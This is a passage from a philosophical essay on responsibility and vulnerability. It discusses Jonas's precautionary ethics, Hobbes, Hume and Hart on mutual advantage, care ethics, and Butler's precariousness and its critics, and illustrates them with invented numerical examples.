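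This seems to confuse a duty to meet responsibilities with a duty to ensure that there is always someone to meet them. A fire brigade ought to put out fires, but if nothing could burn any more, it would be no tragedy if the brigade closed down. If human beings disappeared, so would most of the people and pets we are responsible for, and whales would probably be safer. A defender of Jonas could reply that whales may one day need us to deflect an asteroid. That would be a reason for human beings to go on existing, but the duty would then depend on how much good they would do and would no longer be unconditional.

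Jonas does not need this duty for most practical purposes. A nuclear war or an engineered plague would kill billions of people who want to live, and that is reason enough to prevent it.

### Giving the bad forecast more weight

People readily restrain themselves when a danger threatens them directly. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes based much of his political theory on the fear of violent death. But the dangers that worried Jonas may arrive only after we are dead, and nobody automatically fears those. He concluded that we have a duty to find out about the distant effects of our actions, and another to let the thought of those effects move us.

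Jonas called this approach a "heuristics of fear" because he thought fear can help us discover what we value. People in a town might never have thought about the night sky until a company proposed to fill it with illuminated advertisements. They would learn from their dismay something about what they want to keep. Jonas thought we learn what matters about human life in the same way, by recoiling from things that would distort it.

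He also proposed that when experts disagree about the long-term effects of a technology, and one of the possible outcomes is catastrophic, we should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He argued that our power to act has outgrown our ability to foresee the results, and that this ignorance is a reason for restraint. He added that although people may take risks with what is their own, nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity in order to make life better.

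Suppose an international agency has to decide whether to release an engineered soil microbe. The figures here are invented. If the microbe works, harvests will rise and a billion people will each gain two years of life, 2 billion years in total, before ordinary plant breeding catches up. But some careful biologists think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the microbe will ruin the world's soils and everyone will starve.

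An expected-value calculation multiplies each outcome by its probability. If 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left, the disaster would take away 320 billion years of life. Multiplied by 1 in 10,000, that is an expected loss of 32 million years. The expected gain is almost 2 billion years, more than sixty times as large, so by this calculation the agency should release the microbe. Under Jonas's rule, the agency should refuse, because competent people made the bad forecast, the disaster would end humanity, and the benefit is an improvement the world can manage without.

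The result changes if the agency counts future generations. If humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, with 8 billion people alive at any time, the disaster would destroy about 800 trillion years of life. The expected loss would be 80 billion years, or forty times the gain. Both methods would then lead to refusal, but they agree only because of these numbers. If the risk were one in a million, the expected loss would fall to 800 million years and the calculation would again favour release, while Jonas would still refuse as long as the forecast was credible. And if the agency expected future lives to contain more misery than happiness, it would have to count their loss as a benefit, which Jonas ruled out.

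Jonas's critics can reply that the rule forbids too much, or else gives no guidance. Refusing to release the microbe could also end humanity, if crop failures led to famine and famine to nuclear war. Both choices would then have a terrible forecast. Jonas partly answers this by allowing people to take extreme risks to prevent a greater disaster, though not to make progress. But the agency would then have to compare probabilities, which is the kind of calculation the rule was meant to replace. For example, if refusing carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of ending humanity and releasing the microbe carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, the agency should release it.

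It is also unclear how credible a bad forecast has to be. Somebody can always imagine a way for a new vaccine to kill everyone. Theis says that Jonas wanted well-informed thought experiments, which excludes fantasies but sets no threshold. Moser cites the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who thought that if we were responsible for every consequence of our actions, we could never act.

The rule is most plausible when serious evidence points to a danger for all of humanity and we can do without the benefit. Within those limits it would still allow most vaccines and other inventions, because people can usually notice when these go wrong and correct the mistake. It also has a practical advantage over the calculation, because nobody knows the true probability of something that has never happened, and the people who estimate it often stand to profit from a low figure.

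### Would survival be enough?

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel objected in *Diskurs und Verantwortung* (1988) that the duty to preserve humanity does not include justice. Rich countries might ensure that the species survived by keeping the world's resources for themselves and letting people in poor countries starve. Apel concluded that we have to preserve humanity and make human life more just at the same time.

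Jonas could point out that he asked for "genuine" human life and not just survival. He also said in the 1972 lecture that the old duties of justice, charity and honesty still hold in everyday dealings between people. On either ground he could condemn a policy of letting the poor starve. But he called the future of humanity the first duty of collective action, which suggests that justice comes second when the two conflict.

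Chernilo describes a less extreme conflict, in which some people today cannot lead a decent life without using up resources that later generations will need. Jonas asked people today to make sacrifices for the future, and Chernilo thinks he left open how much we may ask of those who already have too little. If responsibility grows with power, as Jonas holds, the rich should make the first and largest sacrifices, because they have the most power over what happens to the planet. But this principle doesn't settle how much coal a poor country may burn in the meantime.

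Apel wanted to settle such questions by discussion. He thought a rule was just if everyone it affects could agree to it in an open debate among equals. This is a better model than parenthood for relations between rich and poor countries, whose citizens can speak for themselves. But newborns and the unborn can't take part in a debate, so somebody has to speak for them, and that person has the one-sided responsibility Jonas described. Adults can also bargain with and threaten each other, and Hobbes thought rules of restraint came from this.

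## Do rules of restraint exist only because people can hurt each other?

According to the theory of mutual advantage, people have rules against killing, robbing and cheating because most adults, unlike newborns and the unborn, can threaten others. Each of us gives up the chance to hurt others so that they will do the same.

### Hobbes on equality and fear

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the observation that people are roughly equal in power. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.

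This equality makes people dangerous to one another. If two men want the same field, each can reasonably hope to get it. A man who sows a crop can expect others to come and take it, and perhaps kill him, so his safest course is to overpower them first, even if he would be happy with a small farm. Hobbes calls this situation war whether or not anyone is fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days, not a single shower. People farm, trade and study little because they can't count on keeping the results.

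Hobbes thinks the fear of death and the hope of living comfortably by their own work give people a reason to leave the state of nature. Each person should be willing to give up his right to do as he likes to others if they give up theirs. If they won't, he has no reason to do it alone, since he would only make himself their prey.

In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes considers someone whom nobody could resist. Ordinary people gave up the right to rule everyone else because they could not win that position by force, and trying to win it put them in danger. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes uses this to explain God's authority. He thinks God's omnipotence gives him the right to make people suffer, whether or not they have sinned, and points out that God answered Job's complaints by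 describing his own power. Hobbes imagines that the irresistible man would defend his subjects as well as himself, so he isn't assuming that such a ruler would be cruel, but the argument from fear gives the ruler no reason to be kind.

### Anna and Ben

Suppose Anna and Ben have neighbouring farms. Each harvest is worth 10 to its owner if nobody raids it. In a raid, the victim loses 5 but the raider gains only 3, because some of the crop gets trampled. The table lists Anna's result before Ben's.

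| What they do in one season | Both can be hurt | Nobody can hurt Anna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only Anna raids | 13, 5 | 13, 5 |
| Only Ben raids | 5, 13 | 10, 10 |
| Both raid | 8, 8 | 13, 5 |

When both can be hurt, each would do better in a single season by raiding, whatever the other did. If Ben holds back, Anna gets 13 by raiding instead of 10, and if he raids, she gets 8 instead of 5. But they will be neighbours for years, and neither knows when that will end. Suppose Ben holds back until Anna raids him and then raids her every season. If she raids him, she gains 3 that season but loses 2 in each later season, when both get 8 instead of 10. Over ten seasons, she would get 85 if she started raiding at once and 100 if she held back. She does better by holding back as long as she expects to have him as a neighbour for at least two seasons after the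 current one, and the same is true for Ben.

Now suppose that nothing Ben does can hurt Anna or her crop, so he can't retaliate effectively. She gets 13 each season she raids him and 10 each season she doesn't, which comes to 130 or 100 over ten seasons. Her reason for restraint has gone, although a raid hurts Ben as much as before.

Anna's reason for restraint disappears before Ben becomes unable to harm her. If his raids take 4 from her, she is only 1 worse off in each later season than in peace, so restraint leaves her better off only if she expects more than three such seasons. If his raids take 3, she gets 10 when they raid each other, the same as in peace, so she has nothing to lose by starting. In this example, the prospect of retaliation protects Ben only if he can take more from Anna than she can gain by attacking him.

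Ben could still try to buy her off. If he handed over 4 from every harvest, Anna would have 14 and he would keep 6, and both would do better than if she raided him. But this arrangement would be closer to a protection racket than to a rule between equals.

### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

David Hume wrote about a whole species in Ben's position in *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argues there that rules of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, get all their merit from being useful. Nobody would need property if nature gave everyone more than enough of everything, or if people all cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing a plank that belongs to someone else.

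Hume then imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they would have no rights or property. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

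So Hume, unlike Hobbes in his argument about irresistible power, gives the strong a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on fear, though he calls it humanity rather than justice. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, doubts that this is enough to protect vulnerable people. Hume thinks almost everyone feels something for anyone who suffers, including animals and characters in plays, but that people seldom act on this feeling outside their own circle and aren't vicious for that. As Zagorac puts it, Hume's humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow". Hume does recognise some duties of humanity, such as a father's duty to care for his children and a rich man's duty to share with people in need, but a powerless stranger mostly depends on other people's generosity. Closeness doesn't guarantee protection either, since many of the threats to vulnerable people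 come from those around them.

Hume's own examples support her. He says that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to see those peoples as men see animals, and to throw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. Humanity was supposed to protect people who could not resist, but here it failed. Hume seems to think that the colonists exaggerated their superiority. But if they had been right about it, then by his account taking people's land would not have been unjust, however cruel it was. It is hard to believe that taking land stops being theft and becomes merely unkind when the takers are powerful enough.

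Hume also mentions women, whom men in many countries had reduced to something like slavery. He thought that men, if they stuck together, were strong enough to keep this up, but that women could usually break up the alliance by charm. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks the position of women led him to write the passage about powerless creatures. She also objects that Hume seems to assume rules can protect only those who helped make them, when children have rights under laws that adults agreed on. She suggests reading him more charitably, as saying that the weak cannot rely on the strong to make such laws.

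### Hart's land crabs

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined that everyone became invulnerable, with unbreakable shells like those of giant land crabs, and got their food from the air by a chemical process inside their bodies. He thought that rules against violence and rules about property would not be necessary for them as they are for us. For people as they are now, he argued, there would be no point in a legal system having any other rules if it lacked these.

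Hart's example has to assume that people don't need to grow food, as well as that they have protective shells. If they still had to grow wheat, they could starve one another by burning the fields, so they would need at least some rules about property.

Hart returned to the subject in "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he lists five obvious facts about human beings that explain why every society has some of the same rules. People are vulnerable to attack. They are roughly equal in power. They care about others, but only to a limited extent, so they are neither angels, who would not need rules, nor devils, who would not keep them. Food and shelter are scarce. People don't always see what is in their long-term interest, or act on it when they do. If people stopped being vulnerable to each other, Hart wrote, "there would vanish one obvious reason" for the rule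 against killing.

Hart claims only that vulnerability gives people a reason to have rules of restraint if they want to survive, and he treats it as a plain fact that most of them do. He distinguishes such reasons from causes. Psychologists might discover that people keep rules only if they were fed and cared for properly in infancy, but that would not be anyone's reason for having the rules.

He also writes of "one" reason, which leaves room for others. Among people's motives for obeying such rules, he mentions self-interest, concern for other people's welfare and respect for the rules themselves. He is explaining what law and conventional morality must contain if people are to survive together, not what makes killing wrong. Nothing he says implies that a man in an unbreakable shell may kill his neighbours, since such a man might have other reasons to hold back, such as caring about them.

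We also learn little about Anna and Ben from the land crabs, because all of the crabs have shells. Approximate equality is more relevant. Hart thought that if some people were vastly more powerful than the rest, the rest could not punish them for breaking the rules. The weak would have to accept the best terms they could get and live under the protection of the strong, much as Ben does when he gives up part of his harvest.

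Hart also conceded, in the 1958 article, that a legal system could have the rules people need in order to survive and still leave a large population of slaves without any protection from violence or theft. He thought that only a system that protected nobody, not even the slave owners, would be pointless. Sherwin (1986), in *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*, complains that Hart's minimum gives the law no moral content. Hart could accept much of this, since he never claimed that the minimum made a legal system just. He also wrote that people whom the law left unprotected would have every moral reason to revolt. This suggests that he judged slavery by a standard other than mutual advantage, because the slave owners may have benefited greatly from it.

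### People who can't hurt anyone

Like the infant in the hut, a man with advanced dementia or a caged hen cannot retaliate. If restraint rests only on mutual advantage, we seem to owe them none.

Alasdair MacIntyre answers in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that the theory starts too late in life. Moral philosophers tend to write as if their readers were always healthy adults and disabled people were a separate group. MacIntyre says everyone is somewhere on a scale of disability and moves along it with age, illness and accidents. Before anyone can bargain, other people must feed and teach her for years without knowing whether she will help them in return. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, connects this with his criticism of Kant. Even if a rational adult can do her duty whatever happens to her, she became rational through an upbringing she did not control.

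MacIntyre concludes that people who bargain depend on relationships that are not bargains. In a good community, people give according to what others need, not in proportion to what they have received. For example, a woman can't raise her parents as they raised her, but she can nurse a neighbour who never did anything for her.

MacIntyre is right that a society of pure bargainers would not last long, because nobody would bring up the next generation. But a selfish man could admit that he owes his life to other people's care and still ask why he should care for anyone else. MacIntyre can reply that the man will probably need care again. That reply appeals to mutual advantage again, though, and gives him no reason to look after a woman who will never be able to do anything for him. MacIntyre says that even she gives us something, because we can learn from her what it is to be wholly responsible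 for another person. That may be true, but she would need care just as much if nobody learned anything from giving it.

Eva Kittay wrote *Love's Labor* (1999) partly from her experience of raising her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and will always need care. Kittay argues that people are equal because each of us is "some mother's child", someone who survived only because another person cared for her. This equality doesn't depend on strength or usefulness, so it includes Sesha. It is less clear how it includes a baby abandoned at birth, because nobody has cared for the baby yet. Kittay could say that someone ought to care for the baby, but then the baby's claim comes from its need rather than from any care it has received.

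Her other argument concerns the people who do the caring. Suppose Ben has a baby to look after. He can't stay up all night guarding his fence, and he has more to lose in a fight, so Anna can get better terms from him than before, although she is no stronger. So the rough equality that Hobbes and Hart relied on is easiest to find among adults who have left the caring to someone else. This is a problem for mutual advantage even if nobody expects it to cover infants, because capable adults can fare badly under it just for looking after infants.

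### What a contract theorist can reply

Defenders of mutual advantage can point out that most children have parents, who can cause trouble for others. If adults care about their children, they will insist on rules that protect them, much as Baier described. But this argument doesn't cover a child whom nobody loves, such as the infant in the mountain hut, because no one will insist on rules to protect that child.

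They can also treat the rules as insurance. Real crabs shed their shells to grow, and for a time afterwards they are soft enough for other crabs to eat. If Hart's armoured people did the same, they would all have a reason to support a rule against attacking anyone without a shell, because each of them would sometimes be without one. Human beings have a similar reason to protect people who have had strokes or developed dementia. The argument doesn't cover hens, because nobody expects to become one, and it is weaker for people with severe disabilities from birth. The adults who make the rules already know they were not born with such disabilities, though they may still worry about their future children.

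The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier accepted this limit in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wrote that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. We may love them and look after them, but the agreement does not require it. Gauthier wanted to find out which rules even someone with no concern for others would have reason to accept, so his argument could not appeal to concern for a disabled child. Those rules do not cover everything we owe one another.

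Other contract theorists don't rely on threats. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and considers letting a trustee object on behalf of a being that can't speak for itself. A trustee for caged hens could object to the cages. That objection would depend on how much the hens suffer, not on how much damage they could do, so the theory doesn't rest on mutual advantage.

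Some actual rules are also hard to explain by mutual advantage. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle cruelly, though nobody feared that the cattle would retaliate. A defender of the mutual-advantage explanation could say that the law served people who disliked seeing animals beaten, but they disliked it because it hurt the animals, so the explanation still depends on concern for beings that could not retaliate.

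Simon Longstaff, who runs The Ethics Centre, draws on Hobbes to warn that people who managed to get rid of their own vulnerability might show no restraint towards everyone else. Jonas thought that people with more power over others owe them more. The two views are compatible, because Longstaff is predicting how the powerful would behave, not saying how they should. His prediction is plausible for people who were holding back only out of fear. But fear can also make people attack. In Hobbes's state of war, a man attacks his neighbour first because he knows how easily his neighbour could kill him.

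## Does recognising vulnerability lead to care or to violence?

Judith Butler saw something like Hobbes's state of war in the United States after 11 September 2001. Americans had discovered that strangers could kill them at home, and within a month their government was bombing Afghanistan. In the essay collection *Precarious Life* (2004), Butler argued that this discovery could have led to a different response, and asked what people might make of grief "besides a cry for war".

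### Bodies in other people's hands

Butler starts from infancy. Before a child can judge whom to trust, other people are already feeding, holding or neglecting her. Adults never fully outgrow this dependence. A man who lives alone still relies on the people who run the waterworks and drive the ambulances, most of whom he will never meet. Grief makes the dependence obvious. A widow may find that she no longer knows who she is, because her tie to her husband was part of who she was.

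Butler concludes that it is a mistake to picture people as separate individuals who later enter into relationships. Butler still defends autonomy and thinks that women, gay people and transgender people have to keep claiming rights over their own bodies, but also thinks that nobody's body is entirely their own.

Butler's later book *Frames of War* (2009) distinguishes precariousness from precarity. Precariousness is the condition of every living body, since an accident or an attack can end any life and no life continues without support. Politics imposes precarity on some people more than others. Anyone can break a leg, but a broken leg is far more dangerous in a town where an army has destroyed the hospital.

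This differs from Heidegger's account of death, which singles each person out. In *Precariousness and Grievability* (2015), an extract from the same book, Butler writes that precariousness shows how far each life is in the hands of others. A newborn survives only because of "a social network of hands".

Butler holds that precariousness grounds duties to provide food, shelter, work, medical care and education, and to protect people from violence, all on equal terms. These duties concern the conditions that allow lives to continue and go well, and Butler denies that we must preserve everything that can die. This account avoids a duty to protect cholera bacteria, but it doesn't explain why the duties exclude bacteria, which also depend on their surroundings.

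### Deaths that nobody mourns

American newspapers printed the names, photographs and life stories of people who died on 11 September, but almost nothing of the kind about the Afghans whom American bombs killed. Butler also describes a Palestinian citizen of the United States who sent the *San Francisco Chronicle* obituaries for two Palestinian families killed by Israeli troops. The newspaper asked for proof of death and said it could accept memorials instead. When he rewrote the obituaries as memorials, it rejected those too, saying it did not want to offend anyone.

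Butler calls a life "grievable" if people would regard its loss as a loss. This depends partly on what Butler calls frames, which include news photographs, official language and habits of seeing. If a government presents a whole population as a threat, its citizens may come to think that killing those people protects life. Butler doubts that anyone can say whether contempt for a population leads to neglect or the other way round, because both seem to happen at once.

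Butler's claim that the value of a life appears only where its loss would matter is ambiguous. It is plausible as a claim about causes, because people take more trouble to protect those they would mourn. But if it meant that a life has value only when somebody would mourn it, the infant in the hut would be worth less than other infants because its family has abandoned it. Butler can't mean that, since the complaint about the Afghan dead is that they deserved mourning and did not get it. Whom people mourn helps explain whom they protect, but being mourned cannot be what gives someone a claim to protection.

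### To wound or to tend

In *Horrorism* (2007), a study of violence against defenceless people, the Italian philosopher Adriana Cavarero points out that a body others can wound is also a body they can tend. People are vulnerable in this double sense all their lives, but they are helpless only when they can neither fight back nor get away. A surgeon and a torturer both work on a helpless person and know how the body can be hurt, so recognising vulnerability can accompany either care or violence.

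If the same exposure can lead to either care or violence, something else must determine which one follows. Ann Murphy developed this objection in *Violence and the Philosophical Imaginary* (2012). She is sympathetic to Butler and Cavarero, but doubts that any particular ethics follows from their description of the body. I may become more generous when I realise how exposed I am, or I may buy a gun. Seeing how exposed you are may make me gentler with you, or it may show me how to get what I want.

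The difficulty grows if vulnerability includes more than openness to harm. René (2025), in *Monarchical Interdependence*, describes how the philosopher Erinn Gilson built on Butler's work by defining vulnerability as an openness to being affected, with good or bad results that nobody can determine in advance. This definition explains why vulnerability is not simply a weakness, since a person whom nothing could affect could not fall in love. But if vulnerability can lead to any outcome, it gives us even less guidance about which outcome to bring about.

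Butler had already conceded much of this. Near the start of *Frames of War*, Butler says that seeing people as precarious doesn't guarantee that anyone will protect them, and can even arouse a desire to destroy them. Butler credits this point to Hegel and the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein. Later in the book, Butler says that shared precariousness "implies, although does not directly entail, certain normative consequences". This raises the question of what "implies" can mean here, if not "entails".

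Part of Butler's answer is that violence often comes from denying vulnerability, not from recognising it. *Good Grief*, a review of *Frames of War* in In These Times, quotes Butler's claim that a violent act can make the attacker seem impossible to injure, because all the visible injuries are on somebody else. Butler thinks something like this happened in 2001. Ten days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush announced that the time for grief was over and the time for action had come. On this view, if Americans had grieved for longer, they might have noticed how many other people lived with the same danger.

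This may well be true of some wars, but it can't be true of all violence. Hobbes's farmer strikes first because he knows his neighbour could kill him. A burglar who ties up a pensioner may know that he can be hurt too. If Butler replied that these men haven't really recognised vulnerability, because otherwise they would have behaved better, then "recognising" would already include responding well, and the claim that recognition leads to care would be true by definition.

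Butler also appeals to equality. Everyone is precarious, so anyone who thinks clearly about precariousness has to object when a government protects some people by exposing others to harm. This is a good argument against someone who says, "You must protect me because I can be hurt," since he has to accept that the same reason applies to an Afghan farmer. But a nationalist may say instead, "You must protect me because I am your fellow citizen." He can admit that foreigners can be hurt just as he can and still deny that this gives him any reason to spare them. To answer him, Butler needs the moral premise that people's lives matter equally, which does not follow from their shared precariousness alone.

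Butler also argues from interdependence that nations that go to war in order to survive make a systematic error, because they are bound to the people they attack. Butler says that this is more than a warning about retaliation. Such a warning would have the same limits as mutual advantage, since a powerful country may have little to fear from a poor one. But we then need to know why being bound to people obliges us to treat them well, given that masters and slaves also depend on each other.

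Murphy is therefore right that nobody can derive an ethics of care from a description of exposed bodies alone. Her objection counts more strongly against the claim that recognising vulnerability will make people more caring than against the claim that another person's vulnerability is a reason to treat her with care. A torturer knows that his prisoner can feel pain and uses this to make her talk. Her capacity for pain is also a reason for him to stop, provided that her pain matters.

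*What's Critical about Vulnerability?* (2016) similarly argues that theorists of vulnerability have said too little about the moral theory behind their criticisms. It draws on theories of recognition, which hold that people need love, respect and esteem from others to develop a secure sense of themselves. This helps to distinguish forms of vulnerability. A child's dependence on a loving parent helps her grow up, while a worker's dependence on a boss who humiliates him damages him. But this distinction relies on an account of what people need to live well, which vulnerability alone does not provide.

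### Mourners and victims

In *Antigone, Interrupted* (2013), the political theorist Bonnie Honig criticises what she calls mortalist humanism, the view that human beings are united above all by the fact that they suffer and die. She worries about an ethics based on grief because enemies can mourn their dead together without changing who rules whom. Butler and many others have admired Sophocles' Antigone for mourning her brother against the king's orders, but Honig insists that Antigone also acts politically, plotting and taking sides. Like Arendt, Honig wants politics to draw on birth as well as death, because people who are born can begin something new.

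Butler wrote in 2004 that to grieve is not to resign oneself to inaction. One of Butler's best examples comes from the early years of the AIDS epidemic, when many Americans thought it shameful to die of the disease. Mourners rejected that shame by holding public vigils and sewing the names of the dead into a huge quilt. Some activists distrusted the vigils and wanted people to get angry instead. The critic Douglas Crimp, himself an activist, replied in 1989 that the movement needed both mourning and militancy.

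So mourning can be political. But this only partly answers Honig, since many Americans who mourned the people killed in the 2001 attacks responded by supporting a war. Grief can give people the energy to act, but to decide what to do, they also need to know who was responsible for the deaths and what would prevent more of them.

Alain Badiou objects to defining human beings by what they can suffer. His book *Ethics* (1993), which appeared before Butler wrote about precariousness, attacks the language of human rights and humanitarian intervention. He thought this language reduced people to victims, and victims to suffering animals, and divided the world into helpless people and the well-off Westerners who came to save them. For Badiou, we become fully human when we are faithful to something greater than our own survival, such as a scientific discovery, a revolution or a love affair. He calls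 anyone who does this an "Immortal", even though they will die.

Badiou is right that a person is more than what others can do to her, but that doesn't make her capacity to suffer irrelevant to what we owe her. If a prisoner stays loyal to her cause under torture, her courage is admirable, but the torture is still wrong largely because of what it does to her. We also owe care to a newborn, who has no cause to be loyal to.

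People can also be both victims and agents. In *Judith Butler on Rethinking Vulnerability, Violence, Resistance* (2020), an extract from *The Force of Nonviolence*, Butler describes refugees in the German city of Würzburg who sewed their lips together in 2012 because the government would not respond to them. They used their own bodies to show how desperate their position was. Butler's other example is Erdem Gündüz, a performance artist who went to Taksim Square in Istanbul in June 2013, after the government had banned assemblies there, and stood still. Hundreds of others joined him, each standing the required distance from the next, so they obeyed the ban while protesting against it.

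### If everyone is vulnerable

Alyson Cole, a political theorist, stated her objection in the title of a 2016 article, "All of Us Are Vulnerable, But Some Are More Vulnerable than Others". She fears that if philosophers call everyone vulnerable, the word will no longer help anyone point out an injustice. A banker and a man sleeping outside his bank are both mortal, but the difference in their circumstances matters more.

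The American legal theorist Martha Fineman has gone further than most in treating vulnerability as universal. As Feeney explains in *A Levinasian Critique of Feminist Theories of Vulnerability* (2023), Fineman objects to laws that assume citizens are independent adults. She thinks the state should build its institutions around the fact that anyone can fall ill, lose a job or grow frail. Fineman says people get resilience, the ability to recover from such things, from hospitals, schools, families and other institutions, although it is often described as a matter of character. If she is right, a man's quick recovery from a heart attack may depend more on his health insurance than on his determination.

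Her view has a practical advantage that Cole's objection leaves out. When only "the vulnerable" receive help, taxpayers can easily think of them as a different sort of person. A public health service treats everyone, so nobody has to prove she belongs to a weak or unfortunate group before seeing a doctor.

Butler can answer the rest of the objection by distinguishing precariousness, the vulnerability everyone shares, from precarity, the greater exposure to harm that political decisions impose on some people. Everyone needs clean water, for example, but the residents of Flint, Michigan, were poisoned because of a particular decision about a poor and mostly Black city. In 2014 officials changed the city's water supply to save money and failed to treat the new water properly, so it drew lead out of the pipes.

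Unequal exposure isn't always unjust, however. A mountaineer is in more danger than a librarian, but nobody has wronged the mountaineer. Butler would say that politics did not cause this danger. But when a government spends its flood budget on the towns beside the river, its decision does leave the towns on the hill with less protection, and they have no reason to complain. To explain why Flint was wronged and the hill towns were not, we need to know what the government owed to each. Cole is right that the concept of vulnerability alone doesn't settle this, but the concept of need doesn't either.

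### Facing an aggressor

Haker (2023), in *Vulnerability in Times of War*, argues that Russia's war in Ukraine exposed a weakness in ethics based on vulnerability. Butler recommends openness to others and an active form of nonviolence. Haker replies that people under military attack may not have these options, and that writers on vulnerability have overemphasised its positive side. She suggests also considering people who are neither attacking nor under attack. They can act as witnesses, speak up for the victims, negotiate and pursue justice. This keeps open the possibility of a moral world of nonviolence and respect, which she calls the "moral Third".

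Butler's nonviolence includes active resistance, such as strikes, boycotts, hunger strikes and breaking through border fences. None of these will reliably stop a column of tanks, so it is more relevant that Butler accepted in *Frames of War* that intervention is sometimes important, for instance to prevent genocide. Butler also warned about governments that claim to be rescuing a people and then impose a regime that suits their own interests.

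Someone who thinks vulnerability is a reason for restraint doesn't have to be a pacifist. If soldiers are shelling a village, the villagers' vulnerability is a reason to stop them, by force if necessary. The soldiers are vulnerable too, which is a reason to use no more force than the defence requires and to treat the wounded after they surrender. A defender who thinks this way can fight and still believe that the enemy's deaths matter.

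Still, Haker has identified a case in which vulnerability can't settle who is justified. Both the villagers and the soldiers can die, and there may be more soldiers than villagers. The defenders are justified because the soldiers are attacking people who have done nothing to deserve it. Levinas brought in justice and the state for such cases, but *Vulnerability and Responsibility* calls his remarks about politics rather vague, so an account of what makes an attack wrongful has to come from somewhere else.

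### When protection becomes control

Helping people can also be a way of controlling them. Butler discusses the familiar criticism that talk of "vulnerable groups" gives power to agencies with their own interests. Officials who classify people as vulnerable may assume that only officials can act. Police forces also expand their powers in the name of protecting the public. Some of the people who most need protection can ask for it only from the state that is threatening them.

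Butler gives the example of Latin America, where men murder nearly 3,000 women a year because they are women. If we speak of women there only as a vulnerable population, we leave out Ni Una Menos ("Not One Less"), a movement that has brought over a million people onto the streets to protest the killings. We may also leave out the police and courts that fail to prosecute the killers.

Butler concludes that "neither vulnerability nor care can serve as the basis of a politics", although Butler had written eleven years earlier that precariousness grounds social obligations. The two statements are compatible if they answer different questions. Refugees' need for food can be a reason to feed them, even if it doesn't determine who should run the camp or whether there should be a camp. Refugees in Germany were largely asking the authorities to stop controlling them when they demanded an end to the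 camps, the freedom to travel within the country, and permission to work and study.

A theory of vulnerability can explain what is wrong with that control. People who depend on a carer or an official for food are also vulnerable to that person. If vulnerability is a reason for care, it must also be a reason for those who provide care to show restraint. The danger remains, but the charge of paternalism is a reason to apply the theory to helpers as well rather than to reject it.

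### Goodin on who owes what

Even if every vulnerable person has a claim to care, no one can look after them all. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin tried to work out who owes what to whom. Most people think they have special duties to their children, friends and clients, and to anyone they have made a promise to. A common explanation is that they agreed to these duties. Goodin thought this explanation fits contracts quite well but families badly, since nobody chooses their parents.

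Goodin argued that in all these relationships one person's interests depend heavily on another person's choices. This is true even of promises. If I promise to drive you to the airport, you won't book a taxi, so you will miss your flight if I don't turn up. He pointed out that the interests of many strangers also depend on our choices, including people in poor countries and people not yet born. If dependence explains our duties to our families, it should create duties to these strangers too.

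His principle is that if A's interests are vulnerable to B's actions and choices, B has a special responsibility to protect them. The more B can affect those interests, the stronger the responsibility. If A depends on a group, the group has to organise itself so that somebody protects A.

### Three people and a broken boiler

Suppose Edith, who is 84, lives alone in a rented flat. Her boiler breaks down at nine o'clock on a freezing night, and three people hear about it. Her neighbour Priya has a warm spare room. Her landlord can bring electric heaters, but not before midnight. Her son, who once promised to look after her, lives six hours away by car. The table gives invented figures for the chance that Edith will be in hospital by morning if only the named person helps.

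| Who acts | What that person does | Chance that Edith ends up in hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | | 30% |
| Priya | takes Edith in at once | 1% |
| The landlord | brings heaters at midnight | 10% |
| Her son | arrives at three in the morning | 20% |

Priya can reduce the risk by 29 percentage points, the landlord by 20 and the son by 10. By Goodin's principle, Priya has the strongest duty to help, although she has promised nothing and had nothing to do with the boiler.

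The landlord is still at fault, especially if he ignored two letters about the boiler in October. He was the only person who could have had it repaired then, so Edith was more vulnerable to him than to anyone else. On Goodin's account, this gave him the strongest duty, and he failed in it. He now owes her a repair and probably some compensation. Neither will come in time to keep her warm at nine o'clock, so Priya should knock on her door.

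The son's promise also matters because, if Edith turned down sheltered housing because she was counting on him, it is part of the reason she is alone in a cold flat. And she depends on him for more than heat. She may be frightened, and a phone call from him might calm her when nobody else could. Under Goodin's principle, different people can therefore be responsible for different interests of the same person.

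The figures also show how all three might fail Edith. If Priya expects the landlord to bring heaters, the risk she can remove falls from 29 points to 9. If the landlord expects Priya to take Edith in, he may think his heaters won't make any difference. Each of the three could reason this way and do nothing. This is why Goodin needs his principle about groups, which gives them a duty to phone one another and make sure that somebody acts.

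The principle could also make an unfair division of care worse. Suppose Priya is at home because she works part-time and looks after her own father. She will probably be the nearest person next time too. The more people rely on her, the more she owes them, while neighbours who are never at home owe very little. Women already do most of this kind of work in many families, and assigning care to whoever is most depended on could give them even more of it. Goodin can reply that the neighbours as a group should share the work or pay for help, but to explain why they should share it fairly, he needs an idea of fairness as well as vulnerability.

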